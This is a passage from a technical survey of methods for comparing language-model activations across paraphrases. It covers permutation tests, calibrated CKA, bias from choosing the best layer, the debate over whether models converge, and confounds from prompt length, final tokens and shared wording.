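3. Recompute the score with exactly the same preprocessing.
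4. Repeat the second and third steps many times. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.
5. Count how many shuffled scores equal or exceed the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. Shuffling breaks only the pairing. Each set keeps its width, outliers and dominant directions, so the shuffled scores include any inflation these cause. For the mean cosine of paraphrase pairs, the shuffled scores centre on the average cosine between originals and randomly chosen paraphrases, which is another form of the anisotropy baseline.

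A p-value does not tell a researcher how far the score exceeds chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore also compute a calibrated score. They take the threshold τ that about 95% of the scores fall at or below, counting the real score along with the shuffled ones, and rescale the real score s:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

In the half-shared example, the raw score s is about 0.965, which looks nearly perfect. But τ is about 0.954, so the calibrated score is about 0.24, which is close to the true value.

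The procedure needs a further step when a researcher computes the score at many layers and reports the best one, because the highest of many chance scores is larger than a typical one. If the 29 states per token in Llama 3.2 3B were independent and each had a 5% chance of passing the test with unrelated activations, at least one would pass 77% of the time. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true figure is lower, but still above 5%.

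The solution is to repeat the selection in every shuffle. The researcher applies the same shuffle to all layers, recomputes the scores, and keeps the highest, then compares the real maximum with the maxima from the shuffles. Gröger and colleagues tested this on unrelated random data arranged as models with 2 to 128 layers. The maximum rose with the number of layers, both for raw scores and when they calibrated each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum. It stayed stable when they calibrated the maximum itself. Any other choice made after seeing the scores, such as the pooling method or the number of components to remove, also needs to be repeated in every shuffle.

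Pooling is worth checking separately. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* describes averaging over tokens as a confounder even when the sets of activations are unrelated, so it includes a control with shuffled pairings.

### What a random pairing leaves unexplained

A score that beats the permutation null shows that originals are related to their own paraphrases, but not necessarily by meaning. Shuffling mostly pairs unrelated prompts, which tend to share fewer words than real paraphrases do, so the real pairs could beat the null even if the model's activations encoded only which words a prompt contained.

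An outlier can also make unrelated activations pass a permutation test. Suppose two sets of activations for the same 100 prompts are unrelated, except that the same prompt lies extremely far from the rest in both. That prompt alone makes CKA high. Only about one shuffle in 100 pairs it with itself, so the p-value would be around 0.01.

Matching each original only with paraphrases on its own topic when shuffling removes topic as an explanation, because the shuffled scores then include any agreement that topic alone produces. This requires several prompts per topic. Two topics with two prompts each allow only four arrangements, so the p-value can't be lower than about 0.25. Controlling for shared wording requires non-paraphrases that have as much word overlap with the originals as the paraphrases do.

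The shuffle must also account for how the prompts were collected. Gröger and colleagues note that their guarantees assume interchangeable rows. If a set contains 50 questions with four wordings each, its 200 rows are not independent, and the researcher should move all four wordings of a question together.

### Whether models converge as they grow

The choice of baseline is central to a current dispute about whether different models come to represent the world in the same way. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network processes images and another text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

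Their main evidence came from mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. This score is the share of an item's k nearest neighbours in one set of activations that are also among its k nearest in the other, averaged over all items. If the two sets are unrelated, each neighbour in the first has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being a neighbour in the second, where n is the number of items, so the expected score is k/(n − 1). For 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, that is about 0.01, regardless of the number of dimensions.

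Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 pictures and their captions from Wikipedia. They compared 12 language models with 17 vision models and, for each of the 204 model pairs, took the highest score over all pairs of layers. They then measured how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibrating the maximum.

| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
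|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that the apparent global convergence came largely from width and from searching over layers, and that models converge only on local relations, that is, on which items are near each other. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Models did not agree on the distances between neighbours. With a very narrow RBF kernel, which depends on exact distances between close items, raw CKA was near 1 but calibrated CKA was about 0.

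Calibration weakened the trend with capability, though the remaining correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA suggests that it did not remove the trend entirely. All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both global and local measures, so the vision and language models do share some global structure.

Two later papers question how to interpret the difference between the global and local scores. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) points out that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once when they compared CKA, which is global and depends on the sizes of similarities, with neighbour overlap, which is local and depends only on which items are neighbours.

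To separate the two, they used a global measure that ignores distances. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all items with the smallest total length, and measures the share of links common to both trees. This overlap also rose with model size after calibration, and across the 204 pairs its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968.

You and colleagues then gave each shared neighbour or link less weight the more its distance differed between the two models. At the loosest setting, where a 10% difference left 91% of the weight, the local and global scores kept 85.6% and 83.0% of their original values. At a setting 100 times stricter, they kept only 5.8% and 5.5%. Some fall was inevitable, since a stricter setting penalises the same mismatch more heavily. The rise in scores with model size also flattened, which is better evidence. You and colleagues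 conclude that models converge on which items are related, locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

In October, Shi and colleagues replied that the spanning tree is less global than it seems. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. If such a link were missing, adding it and removing the item's longer link from the resulting loop would make the tree shorter. In the vision and language models they studied, about 88% of the links that both trees shared were nearest-neighbour links. The other shared links exceeded chance, but Shi and colleagues did not establish that they increased with model size. The near-perfect correlation with neighbour overlap is therefore weak evidence of global convergence.

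Shi and colleagues also argue that calibrating a maximum over layers can create or reverse a trend. The chance level of CKA depends on the participation ratio, so the layers with the highest participation ratio largely determine the threshold, even if the best real score comes from other layers. For example, if a small model has a best score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.35 and 0.25, calibration reverses their order, giving the smaller model 0.22 and the larger one 0.13. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration did not reverse the trend. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

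This argument explains linear CKA better than debiased CKA, which averages 0 under shuffling at every layer. Calibration should barely affect the trend in debiased CKA unless the models' scores differ by no more than chance fluctuations, yet Gröger and colleagues found that the trend fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration.

Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of items. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the overlap between vision and language models collapses on much larger sets of items if k stays fixed. Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 items but only 0.001% of a million, so the larger set tests agreement at a much finer scale. When Shi and colleagues increased k in proportion to the number of items, the overlap stayed close to stable with some of the encoders they tested. An overlap score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing both k and the number of items.

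In a paraphrase study, repeating the layer selection inside each shuffle is still a valid test of whether any relation exists, despite the dispute. However, the dispute makes calibrated maxima unreliable for ranking models by how similarly they represent different wordings of the same content. Choosing the layer in advance is safer for that purpose.

Neighbour overlap can also be high just because both sets of activations group the prompts by topic, even when the chance level is low. With 200 prompts, ten on each of 20 topics, and k set to 9, this grouping would give every prompt the same nine neighbours in both sets. The overlap would then be 1 even if the model confused all the questions within each topic. Shuffling within topics would reveal this, because every shuffled score would also be 1.

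### Untrained networks as a baseline

The permutation null gives the score for unrelated pairings. A network with random parameters gives a different baseline, the score that the prompts and the architecture produce without any learning. Even in an untrained model, two prompts that share words start with some identical token vectors, so their activations may be similar.

The size of this effect depends on how much of its inputs a random network preserves, and two simulations appear to conflict. Gröger and colleagues passed the same random inputs through pairs of independent random networks, which they describe as sharing no systematic structure. Raw CKA rose with width, while calibrated CKA stayed at 0. Chun and colleagues passed the same inputs through two independent sets of random linear weights, but treated the results as perfectly aligned, with a true CKA of 1. With enough outputs, random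 linear weights nearly preserve the dot products among inputs, so both sets of outputs have nearly the same geometry as the inputs.

The second description is the safer assumption for prompts. For random linear weights, Chun and colleagues' formula implies that agreement is low only when the inputs vary in far more directions than the network has outputs. That is unlikely for a language model with thousands of dimensions and a few hundred prompts. If so, an untrained model could score above the permutation null, and such a score would not show that training had taught a model anything about paraphrases. The noisy image classifiers that scored 0.99 in their first layers in Cui and colleagues' test support the same conclusion.

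The baseline keeps the architecture, tokeniser, prompts, pooling and preprocessing the same but replaces the trained parameters with a random initialisation. Repeating this with several initialisations shows how much the baseline varies. Trained and untrained activations may have different participation ratios, so the comparison should use debiased CKA or calibrate each score against shuffles of the same activations. A second version keeps the trained token vectors and randomises only the layers, which separates what the layers contribute from what the token vectors contain.

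A trained model that scores above this untrained baseline has learned something that makes originals and paraphrases more alike, but what it learned could still be topic or style. Outliers can also distort the comparison in either direction. Massive activations probably develop during training, so an untrained model may have a low mean-pooled cosine simply because it lacks them. Removing the first token and standardising both sets of activations before scoring reduces that difference.

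## Length, token position and shared words in paraphrase comparisons

A prompt and its paraphrase often have similar lengths, end in the same token and share several words. Any of these can help raise a paraphrase score above the permutation null, even if meaning contributes nothing.

### Why longer prompts have higher cosines

Mean pooling gives every prompt one vector, whatever its length. *LinguaMap* defends mean pooling for translations because tokenization differs so much between languages that matching individual tokens would add noise. But pooled activations become more alike as prompts get longer.

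Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive this effect from a simple model. They treat each token's activation as a shared offset μ, the same for every token at that layer, plus independent random noise. The average over n tokens still contains all of μ, but the noise shrinks by a factor of √n. Long prompts therefore have pooled activations close to μ, and so close to one another. For unrelated prompts with m and n tokens, the expected cosine is approximately

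cos ≈ 1 / (√(1 + ρ/m) · √(1 + ρ/n))

where ρ is the average squared length of one token's noise divided by the squared length of μ. The cosine rises with both m and n.

For two single tokens, the formula gives 1/(1 + ρ), which is the layer's anisotropy (the average cosine of random pairs). The table shows the cosine calculated from this value for unrelated prompts of 7 and 9 tokens (the lengths of the two boiling questions) and for prompts ten times as long.

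| Average cosine of two random tokens | 7 and 9 tokens | 70 and 90 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The effect grows with anisotropy, as Mitra and Kumar expect, but only up to a point. Unrelated prompts score 0 at any length when there is no offset and almost 1 at any length when the offset is very large, which leaves little room for an effect.

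The non-paraphrase pairs need the same lengths as the paraphrase pairs. Matching the two lengths within each pair isn't enough, because two 70-token prompts still score higher than two 7-token prompts.

Centring by subtracting μ brings the expected cosine of unrelated prompts to about 0, but the cosine of related prompts still depends on length. Two paraphrases share a topic, which acts as an offset common to both. Their centred cosine rises with length as the noise around the topic averages out.

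Massive activations at the first token have the opposite effect, because averaging dilutes them more in longer prompts. The direction of the length effect can therefore differ between models, so researchers should measure it on their own prompts.

### How much length explained in code and translations

Mitra and Kumar tested the effect on four code models, using 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Earlier work had reported that such models represent other programming languages in a Python-like way. For each problem, Mitra and Kumar calculated how much closer the other languages were to Python than to one another, averaged over the middle layers. They tried to predict this "Python proximity" from the ratio of the lowest token count to the highest.

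With mean-pooled cosine, the length ratio alone explained 52% to 75% of the variance, depending on the model. Adding the depth of each program's syntax tree and the share of common tokens raised this by at most one percentage point. In CodeLlama-7B, switching from cosine to CKA reduced the variance explained by the three predictors together from 72% to 13%, and the coefficient for length went from +0.86 to −0.37.

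The effect was smaller in ordinary language. In Mistral-7B, length explained 23% of the variance in cosine similarity for 442 English–French sentence pairs and 33% for 428 English–German pairs. It explained less than 1% of the variance in CKA for either set.

However, the formula does not fully support their account of Python. They argue that Python's short programs inflate its similarity to other languages, but the formula predicts lower cosines for shorter texts. It could explain why Python's proximity rises as program lengths become more equal, but not why the language with the shortest programs would look like the centre.

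### Whether CKA avoids the problem

Mitra and Kumar recommend CKA whenever lengths vary. They also use it to argue that much of the convergence between a model's representations of different languages is real. The average CKA was 0.9997 for both language pairs in Mistral-7B. For Python against the other programming languages, it was 0.997 in CodeLlama-13B, 0.91 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 0.65 in CodeLlama-7B and 0.52 in CodeLlama-7B's Python version. However, they attribute the special position of English or Python to the metric.

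CKA scores are weak evidence for convergence when each row is a token that appears in both texts. In an English sentence and its French translation, these shared tokens are likely to be names, numbers and punctuation. They start from identical vectors in both sentences, so their similarity is little evidence that the model treats "water" and "eau" alike.

Some sentence pairs may also have had very few rows, since the minimum was three shared tokens. With three rows, the participation ratio must lie between 1 and 2, so the formula for chance-level CKA gives a value between 0.5 and 1. Mitra and Kumar report no scores for mismatched sentences, which would have shown how much of the 0.9997 was due to chance.

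The shared offset may also be a problem. Standard CKA subtracts each column's mean first, but the formula in the paper omits this step, and the paper describes linear CKA as sensitive to translation. If the calculation also left out centring, a large offset would push every score towards 1. A score that hardly varies can't correlate with length, so length may explain little of the variance in Mistral-7B because the scores are all close to 1, not because CKA is a better measure.

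CKA also has the weaknesses that Davari and colleagues demonstrated, which Mitra and Kumar acknowledge. In a paraphrase study with one row per prompt, switching to CKA may not avoid pooling, because each row could be an average over tokens. Mitra and Kumar's other recommendations are safer: reporting token counts, comparing subsets matched for length, reducing anisotropy and checking that a finding holds under several metrics.

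### What a shared final token contributes

Comparing prompts at their last token avoids averaging but makes the result depend on what that token is. Chat templates usually end with a marker that opens the model's turn, so the last token is the same for every prompt. Its activation starts from the same vector each time, and the model uses it for the same task, predicting the first token of a reply. Both can make the final activations similar whatever the request.

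Suppose the final activation is the sum of a template part and a request part. Two unrelated prompts share a template, and their request parts are perpendicular to each other and to the template part. The cosine between the activations is 0.5 if the template and request parts have equal length, and 0.9 if the template part is three times as long.

A random-pair baseline includes this effect if every prompt uses the same template. Centring on prompts with that template removes the constant part. Neither remedy works if only the paraphrase pairs share an ending. For example, if each paraphrase keeps its original's last word, random pairs will usually end in different words and score lower for that reason alone.

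Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied a closely related question, but they compared words inside sentences and did not test templates. They took 407 words with several meanings, such as "bank", and compared activations at the word itself when the word, the meaning, both or neither matched. In all nine models, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosines were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

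The advantage of word form over meaning is the gap between those two conditions divided by the gap between the most and least similar conditions. In GPT-2, this ratio fell from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth, so word form still outweighed meaning in later layers, but by less. The activations came from inside the feed-forward networks, so the size of the effect may differ in the residual stream.

Length can also affect cosine similarity when the comparison uses a single token. Mitra and Kumar compared captions of varying length with one fixed image in CLIP, a model that handles text and images. Length explained 21% of the variance in cosine when they used the token that ends each caption, and less than 1% when they averaged over all tokens.

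Tokenisation is another source of variation. *TokDrift* (2025) rewrote code in ways that kept its meaning but changed how it split into tokens. In Qwen-32B, the cosine between activations at the last token of each changed sequence was high in the middle layers and dropped again in the final layer. A comparison with edits of similar size that change what the code does would show how much of the middle-layer similarity depends on meaning.

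### When shared words outweigh meaning

Reordering the words in a sentence can change its meaning, as in "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built *PAWS*, a dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs with high word overlap, including both paraphrases and non-paraphrases.

The researchers made sentence pairs in two ways. One method swapped words or phrases of the same type, such as two place names, and used a language model to keep only natural-sounding results. Most of these pairs were not paraphrases. The other method translated sentences into German and back, which mostly produced paraphrases with small changes in wording or order. Five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the pairs on which at least four agreed.

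After fine-tuning on Quora question pairs, BERT was over 90% accurate on that dataset but only 33% accurate on PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised its PAWS accuracy to 85%. High word overlap predicted shared meaning well in the original Quora dataset, so BERT could succeed there without learning the difference that PAWS tests.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested language models' activations in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* using groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shared many words with the original but had a different meaning. A layer passed if its activations for the original and paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to those for the distractor. If the distances were random, a layer would pass one time in three.

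In tests of every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, as well as models trained to compare texts, shared words caused errors at all depths. In the general-purpose models, performance with mean pooling (averaging over tokens) often dipped around the middle of the network, while last-token performance stagnated there. Performance recovered in later layers. On CounterFact, a dataset of short factual statements, the last token consistently did worse than mean pooling.

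Their second experiment rules out a simple explanation for the dip. They trained linear classifiers to identify each input token from its activation. Accuracy was lowest around the middle layers, where overlap errors were most common. A layer's distances therefore don't necessarily reflect meaning just because its tokens are harder to identify.

### Evidence for shared content in the middle layers

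Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, reach a more positive conclusion about middle layers. Their paper, accepted at ICML 2026, mainly studies the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3. They used about 2,000 short English sentences and a paraphrase of each with a different sentence structure. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" became "The rules must be followed with care". They removed pairs whose word overlap was 0.65 or more.

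Each sentence's activation was an average over its last three tokens or a concatenation of them. To compare originals with paraphrases, they looked at neighbours. For each original, they found its nearest neighbour among the other originals, then checked how close the same two sentences were in the paraphrase set. If sentence 40 was nearest to sentence 12 among the originals, they counted where paraphrase 40 ranked among the neighbours of paraphrase 12. They repeated this in the other direction and combined the ranks:

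similarity = 1 − (sum of all the ranks) / N²

where N is the number of sentences. Unrelated sets score about 0, and sets with the same nearest neighbours score almost 1. With 2,000 sentences, a score of 0.9 means that the average rank was 100, so a high score can still allow considerable disagreement.

Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the middle layers and lower again in the last one. When the researchers shuffled the pairings, similarity was about 0 at every layer. Shared words alone probably don't explain the rise, because their effect should be strongest in the early layers. Translations into six languages followed much the same pattern, although they share few words with the English originals.

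The researchers then tried to remove the common content. They averaged each sentence's activations over its six translations to obtain a "semantic centroid", and subtracted the component along this centroid from the activations of both the original and the paraphrase. This strongly reduced the similarity of paraphrases, mainly in the central layers. Removing another sentence's centroid reduced it less, so the effect was partly specific to the sentence's content.

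In a separate test, Acevedo and colleagues measured directly whether a sentence lies close to its own paraphrase, which a neighbour score cannot show. They centred both sets of activations, then ranked all the paraphrases by their cosine with each original. At DeepSeek-V3's best layer, the correct paraphrase was among the top three for 85% of sentences, compared with well under 1% expected by chance.

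| Model | No removal | Own semantic centroid removed | Another sentence's centroid removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85% | 66% | 83% |
| Qwen2-7B | 91% | 66% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 42% | 53% |

However, sentences with unrelated meanings can also have high neighbour similarity. The researchers paired sentences that had the same sequence of word types but unrelated content, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". With concatenated tokens, these pairs scored above 0.7 at every layer. The paraphrases had different structures by design, so sentence structure is less likely to explain their similarity.

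Differences between models may account for part of the disagreement with Rizwan and colleagues about middle layers. In Gemma 3 12B, similarity between paraphrases peaked much earlier than in DeepSeek-V3 and then fell to its lowest point. Rizwan and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 models. The comparison sentences differed too, which may also matter because a layer can distinguish a sentence about rules from one about a fox while failing to separate two sentences about rules.

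*Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) used both kinds of contrast in nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters. Each of its 1,400 groups contained an original prompt, 20 paraphrases and 20 prompts with other meanings. One paraphrase of "What is the official language of France?" was "Which language holds official status in France?" The prompts with other meanings included one question about France's national currency and another about which river is the longest in South America.

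They took the last token's activation and subtracted the original's from that of each variant. They then searched for directions v with a large ratio

λ(v) = (average squared change along v when the meaning changes) / (average squared change along v when only the wording changes)

A large ratio means the activation moves along v when the meaning changes but barely moves along it under paraphrase. The method uses only ten paraphrases to find the directions for each group, so many directions would show no movement by chance. It therefore adds a small constant to the denominator's matrix and is tested on other variants.

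Only 1% to 2.3% of the squared length of the difference between different groups' average activations lay outside the directions with large ratios. Differences in meaning therefore lay mostly in a small part of the activation space.

That result comes from comparing whole groups of prompts, which usually differ in topic, so topic could account for much of it. The currency question is a harder test than the river question because it shares more words with the original than the paraphrase does. Reporting the two kinds of contrast separately would show whether the same directions also distinguish prompts on the same topic.

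### Paraphrases against equally similar wording

*Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026) tests whether activations can distinguish paraphrases from non-paraphrases when shared words give no help. It uses sentence pairs from PAWS-X, a multilingual version of PAWS, selected so that average word overlap is the same for paraphrases and non-paraphrases. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, who has not yet released the code.

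The results are given as AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the English test pairs, a score based only on word overlap had an AUC of about 0.47 to 0.55.

Deng compared four ways of scoring the same pairs:

- **Separate cosine** runs each sentence through the model alone and compares the last tokens.
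- **The separate probe** is a linear classifier that receives the products and absolute differences of the two activations' entries, after reducing the number of dimensions.
- **Late fusion** gives a linear classifier the two separate activations joined end to end.
- **The joint probe** puts both sentences in one prompt and classifies the activation at its last token.

A shuffle control replaces the second sentence in the joint prompt with one from another pair. This keeps the format but breaks the pairing, so the AUC should fall to 0.5 if the probe depends on how the two sentences relate.

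| Model | Separate cosine | Separate probe | Late fusion | Joint probe | Joint, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.614 | 0.615 | 0.541 | 0.950 | 0.496 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.553 | 0.563 | 0.508 | 0.915 | 0.499 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.530 | 0.514 | 0.473 | 0.897 | 0.542 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.529 | 0.544 | 0.568 | 0.789 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.521 | 0.566 | 0.513 | 0.756 | 0.457 |

The joint probe reached 0.90 to 0.96 in Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B and every Qwen2.5 model from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Cosine similarity between separately processed sentences reached only 0.57 to 0.64 in the models tested, even after averaging over tokens. Deng concludes that models compute whether two sentences have the same meaning when they process the sentences together, and that this relation is not a property of the separate activations.

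The late-fusion result supports that conclusion less than Deng suggests. A linear classifier on two joined activations can only give each sentence its own score and add the two. Suppose one number in each activation is +1 for flights to Florida and −1 for flights to New York. Two sentences match when these numbers have the same sign, but no weighted sum ranks both matching combinations above both mismatched ones. Late fusion would therefore fail even if each activation encoded the direction of travel perfectly. The separate probe is a fairer test because the product of the two numbers is +1 exactly when they match, but the probe still reached only 0.51 to 0.64.

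Most PAWS non-paraphrases come from word swapping and most paraphrases from back translation, so a classifier might succeed by recognising unnatural sentences. Late fusion is a useful check for this because it could exploit such clues from single sentences. Its near-chance scores suggest that the clues contributed little.

More powerful classifiers recovered some of the distinction from the separate activations. Deng trained a small transformer that could compare every token of one sentence with every token of the other. It scored 0.46 to 0.58 with up to 20,000 training pairs, but with the full 49,000 it scored 0.68 to 0.70 in four models and 0.87 in Qwen2.5-14B. A simpler nonlinear network on pooled activations scored 0.72 to 0.75. The joint probe needed only about 1,200 pairs.

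The separate activations therefore contain at least some of the information needed to recognise a paraphrase. This does not show that paraphrases converge, because a classifier with enough training can learn to work out meaning from activations that still encode the words and their order, much as the language model does in the joint pass.

Deng found a similar gap with real questions from Quora. One test paired each question once with a duplicate and once with a non-duplicate that shared about as many words. Separate cosine scored 0.58 to 0.62, and the joint probe scored 0.80 to 0.83. The result is therefore less likely to depend on the artificial word swaps in PAWS, though some tests had only 150 to 500 pairs.

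### Whether the two results conflict

Acevedo and colleagues found the right paraphrase among a large set of mostly unrelated sentences. Deng tested whether a paraphrase scores higher than a non-paraphrase with equally similar wording. Both results can hold if an activation mainly encodes which things a sentence mentions and only weakly encodes how they relate. "Flights from New York to Florida" would then be easy to match with its paraphrase among sentences about rules, foxes and inns, but hard to distinguish from "Flights from Florida to New York".

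The readouts also differ. Acevedo and colleagues centred the activations for their paraphrase search and averaged the last three tokens, while Deng used cosine at the last token. AUC is unaffected by a constant added to every score, as Deng argues, but an offset or a high-variance dimension in the activations can still change which pairs score highest. Deng's separate probe partly addresses this problem because it learns its own weights. It performed poorly, so preprocessing is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

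The papers disagree about interpretation. Acevedo and colleagues describe the common component as semantic, but their comparisons do not separate a sentence's full meaning from its topic and the things it mentions. Deng claims in the title that embeddings do not contain "meaning identity", but the experiments mainly concern fine distinctions between sentences with similar words. One could test both interpretations by adding a word-swapped distractor for every sentence to Acevedo and colleagues' paraphrase search. If the correct paraphrase still ranked above the distractor, the central layers would encode more than topic.

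### Crossing meaning with wording

A four-way design lets researchers measure the effects of meaning and wording separately. It compares an original prompt with four others, such as these for "What is the cheapest flight from New York to Florida?":

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | What is the cheapest flight to Florida from New York? | Which airfare costs least for someone leaving NYC for the Sunshine State? |
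| Different meaning | What is the cheapest flight from Florida to New York? | Which airfare costs least for someone leaving the Sunshine State for NYC? |

The two prompts in each column use the same words in a different order, so they overlap equally with the original and are almost the same length. All four prompts are about the same topic. A fixed template can keep the final token the same. An unrelated prompt of similar length provides a baseline for all four scores.

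Suppose the cosines with the original are 0.95 and 0.80 in the top row and 0.93 and 0.76 in the bottom row. Keeping the meaning the same adds 0.02 when the wording is similar and 0.04 when it is different. Keeping the wording similar adds 0.15 when the meaning is the same and 0.17 when it is different. Wording therefore affects these activations far more than meaning does. Ait Hou and Hwa's ratio would be (0.93 − 0.80) / (0.95 − 0.76), or 0.68.

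Comparing prompts within a column tests whether a paraphrase is closer than a non-paraphrase with equally similar wording, as Deng's word matching does. Comparing the top right prompt with the bottom left one is a harder test, because the non-paraphrase has the more similar wording. Rizwan and colleagues use this kind of test. Activations can pass the first test and fail the second, as they do in the example. This would mean that they encode some of the difference in meaning, but that wording affects distance more.

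The design needs many original prompts because the result for a single example may depend on the quirks of that sentence rather than its meaning. Researchers should report how often each comparison favours meaning, along with the average cosines. They should resample whole groups of prompts to calculate uncertainty. Independent raters should also confirm which prompts have the same meaning, as they did for PAWS.

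The changes in meaning should include negation, quantities, attributes and who does what to whom, as well as reversed directions. Rizwan and colleagues found that models trained to compare texts were almost perfect when the distractor named a different entity, but performed poorly when only an attribute, such as colour, or a relation between objects changed. An average over all kinds of change could hide that failure.

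## When similar activations lead to different outputs, and the reverse

Suppose a model answers "yes" when the second coordinate of an activation is positive and "no" when it is negative. The activations (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but the model gives opposite answers for them. The activations (10, 0.1) and (−10, 0.1) have a cosine similarity of −0.9998, but the model answers "yes" for both.

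Timkey and van Schijndel found the same mismatch in trained models. In some late layers, the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity hardly affected the models' predictions.

### Relating a difference in activations to a difference in output

Liu and Chu relate the difference between two prompts' activations to the difference in output with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved function by a straight line near one point. Let h₀ and h₁ be the activations for two equivalent prompts at the same layer. Let g be the gradient at h₀, which lists how fast the log probability of a chosen next token changes with each entry of the activation. Then

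change in log probability ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the change is at most about ‖g‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

In the yes/no model, the gradient of the result is (0, 5). The first pair of activations differs by (0, −0.2), so the result changes by −1 and the bound is 1. The second pair differs by (−20, 0), so the bound is 100, but the result doesn't change. The bound uses only the size of the difference, while the actual change also depends on its direction. In the 3,072 dimensions of Llama 3.2 3B, a difference in a random direction would typically change the output by about 1/55 of the bound.

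Liu and Chu computed both factors for 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. The gradient shrank with depth, but the distance between equivalent prompts grew faster, so their product, the bound, rose through the layers. The rise in the bound is more robust evidence than the growth in distance alone. If a layer's activations all doubled in length and the later layers compensated, the distance would double, but the gradient would halve and the bound would stay the same.

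Liu and Chu conclude that the high bound makes it hard for a model to give equivalent prompts the same probabilities. But the difference in output between two prompts is the same whichever layer is used to compute the bound, so a bound that rises with depth is getting looser, which does not mean the outputs are moving apart. The approximation is also reliable only for small differences, and they acknowledge that it may introduce errors.

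One of their checks shows that the bound only loosely follows the output. When they tracked the probability of a random digit instead of an answer letter, the bound was higher, but the actual change in log probability was much lower.

The same problem affects their ranking of text changes. Typing errors usually moved the activations farthest, followed by changes in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by replacing one to three words with synonyms. They treat this as a ranking of how likely each change is to alter the output, but it is based on distances between activations. A typing error can break a word into unfamiliar tokens and move the activation far in directions that don't affect the output.

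### Ambiguous words in late layers

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, looked for cases where activations become more alike while the predictions made from them become less alike. They put words such as "mouse" into two sentences, one about the animal and one about the computer device, and compared the activations at that word. Depending on the model, the main experiment used 156 to 167 pairs with unrelated meanings and 86 to 94 with related ones.

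They also estimated what the model would predict at each layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate activation. They compared the two predictions by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities and is larger the more they differ. The table gives the results for words with unrelated meanings, where cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. For the two larger models, the prediction figures are ranks from 0 to 1 because some divergences were infinite.

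| Model | Cosine distance: early, middle, late | Difference in predictions: early, middle, late |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07, 0.22, 0.17 | 2.1, 10.7, 16.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 0.14, 0.46, 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 0.14, 0.53, 0.89 |

In all three models, the activations became somewhat more similar again in late layers, where the predictions differed most. Scott and colleagues then swapped the word's activation between the two sentences. After a swap in an early layer, 23% to 34% of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the sentence the activation came from, compared with about 95% after a swap in a late layer. The late activations therefore still contained what the model needed to make different predictions. A high figure is expected, though, because a swap near the end replaces most of what the output step uses.

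The title overstates how similar the activations became. In Llama, a distance of 0.48 in the late layers means a cosine similarity of 0.52, no higher than in the early layers. In Qwen, the distance rose again in the last layer and was not significantly different from the average of the other layers. The predictions were also bound to differ, because Scott and colleagues kept only pairs for which the model's next-token predictions clearly differed.

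Some of the difference may have little to do with meaning. One of their pairs contrasts "The bank of the river was muddy" with "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". In a decoder-only model, the activation at "bank" depends only on the text up to that word, and in both sentences the clue to its meaning comes later. Any difference between the two activations therefore comes from the opening words, "The" and "I need to go to the". In other pairs, the clue comes first, as in "wireless mouse".

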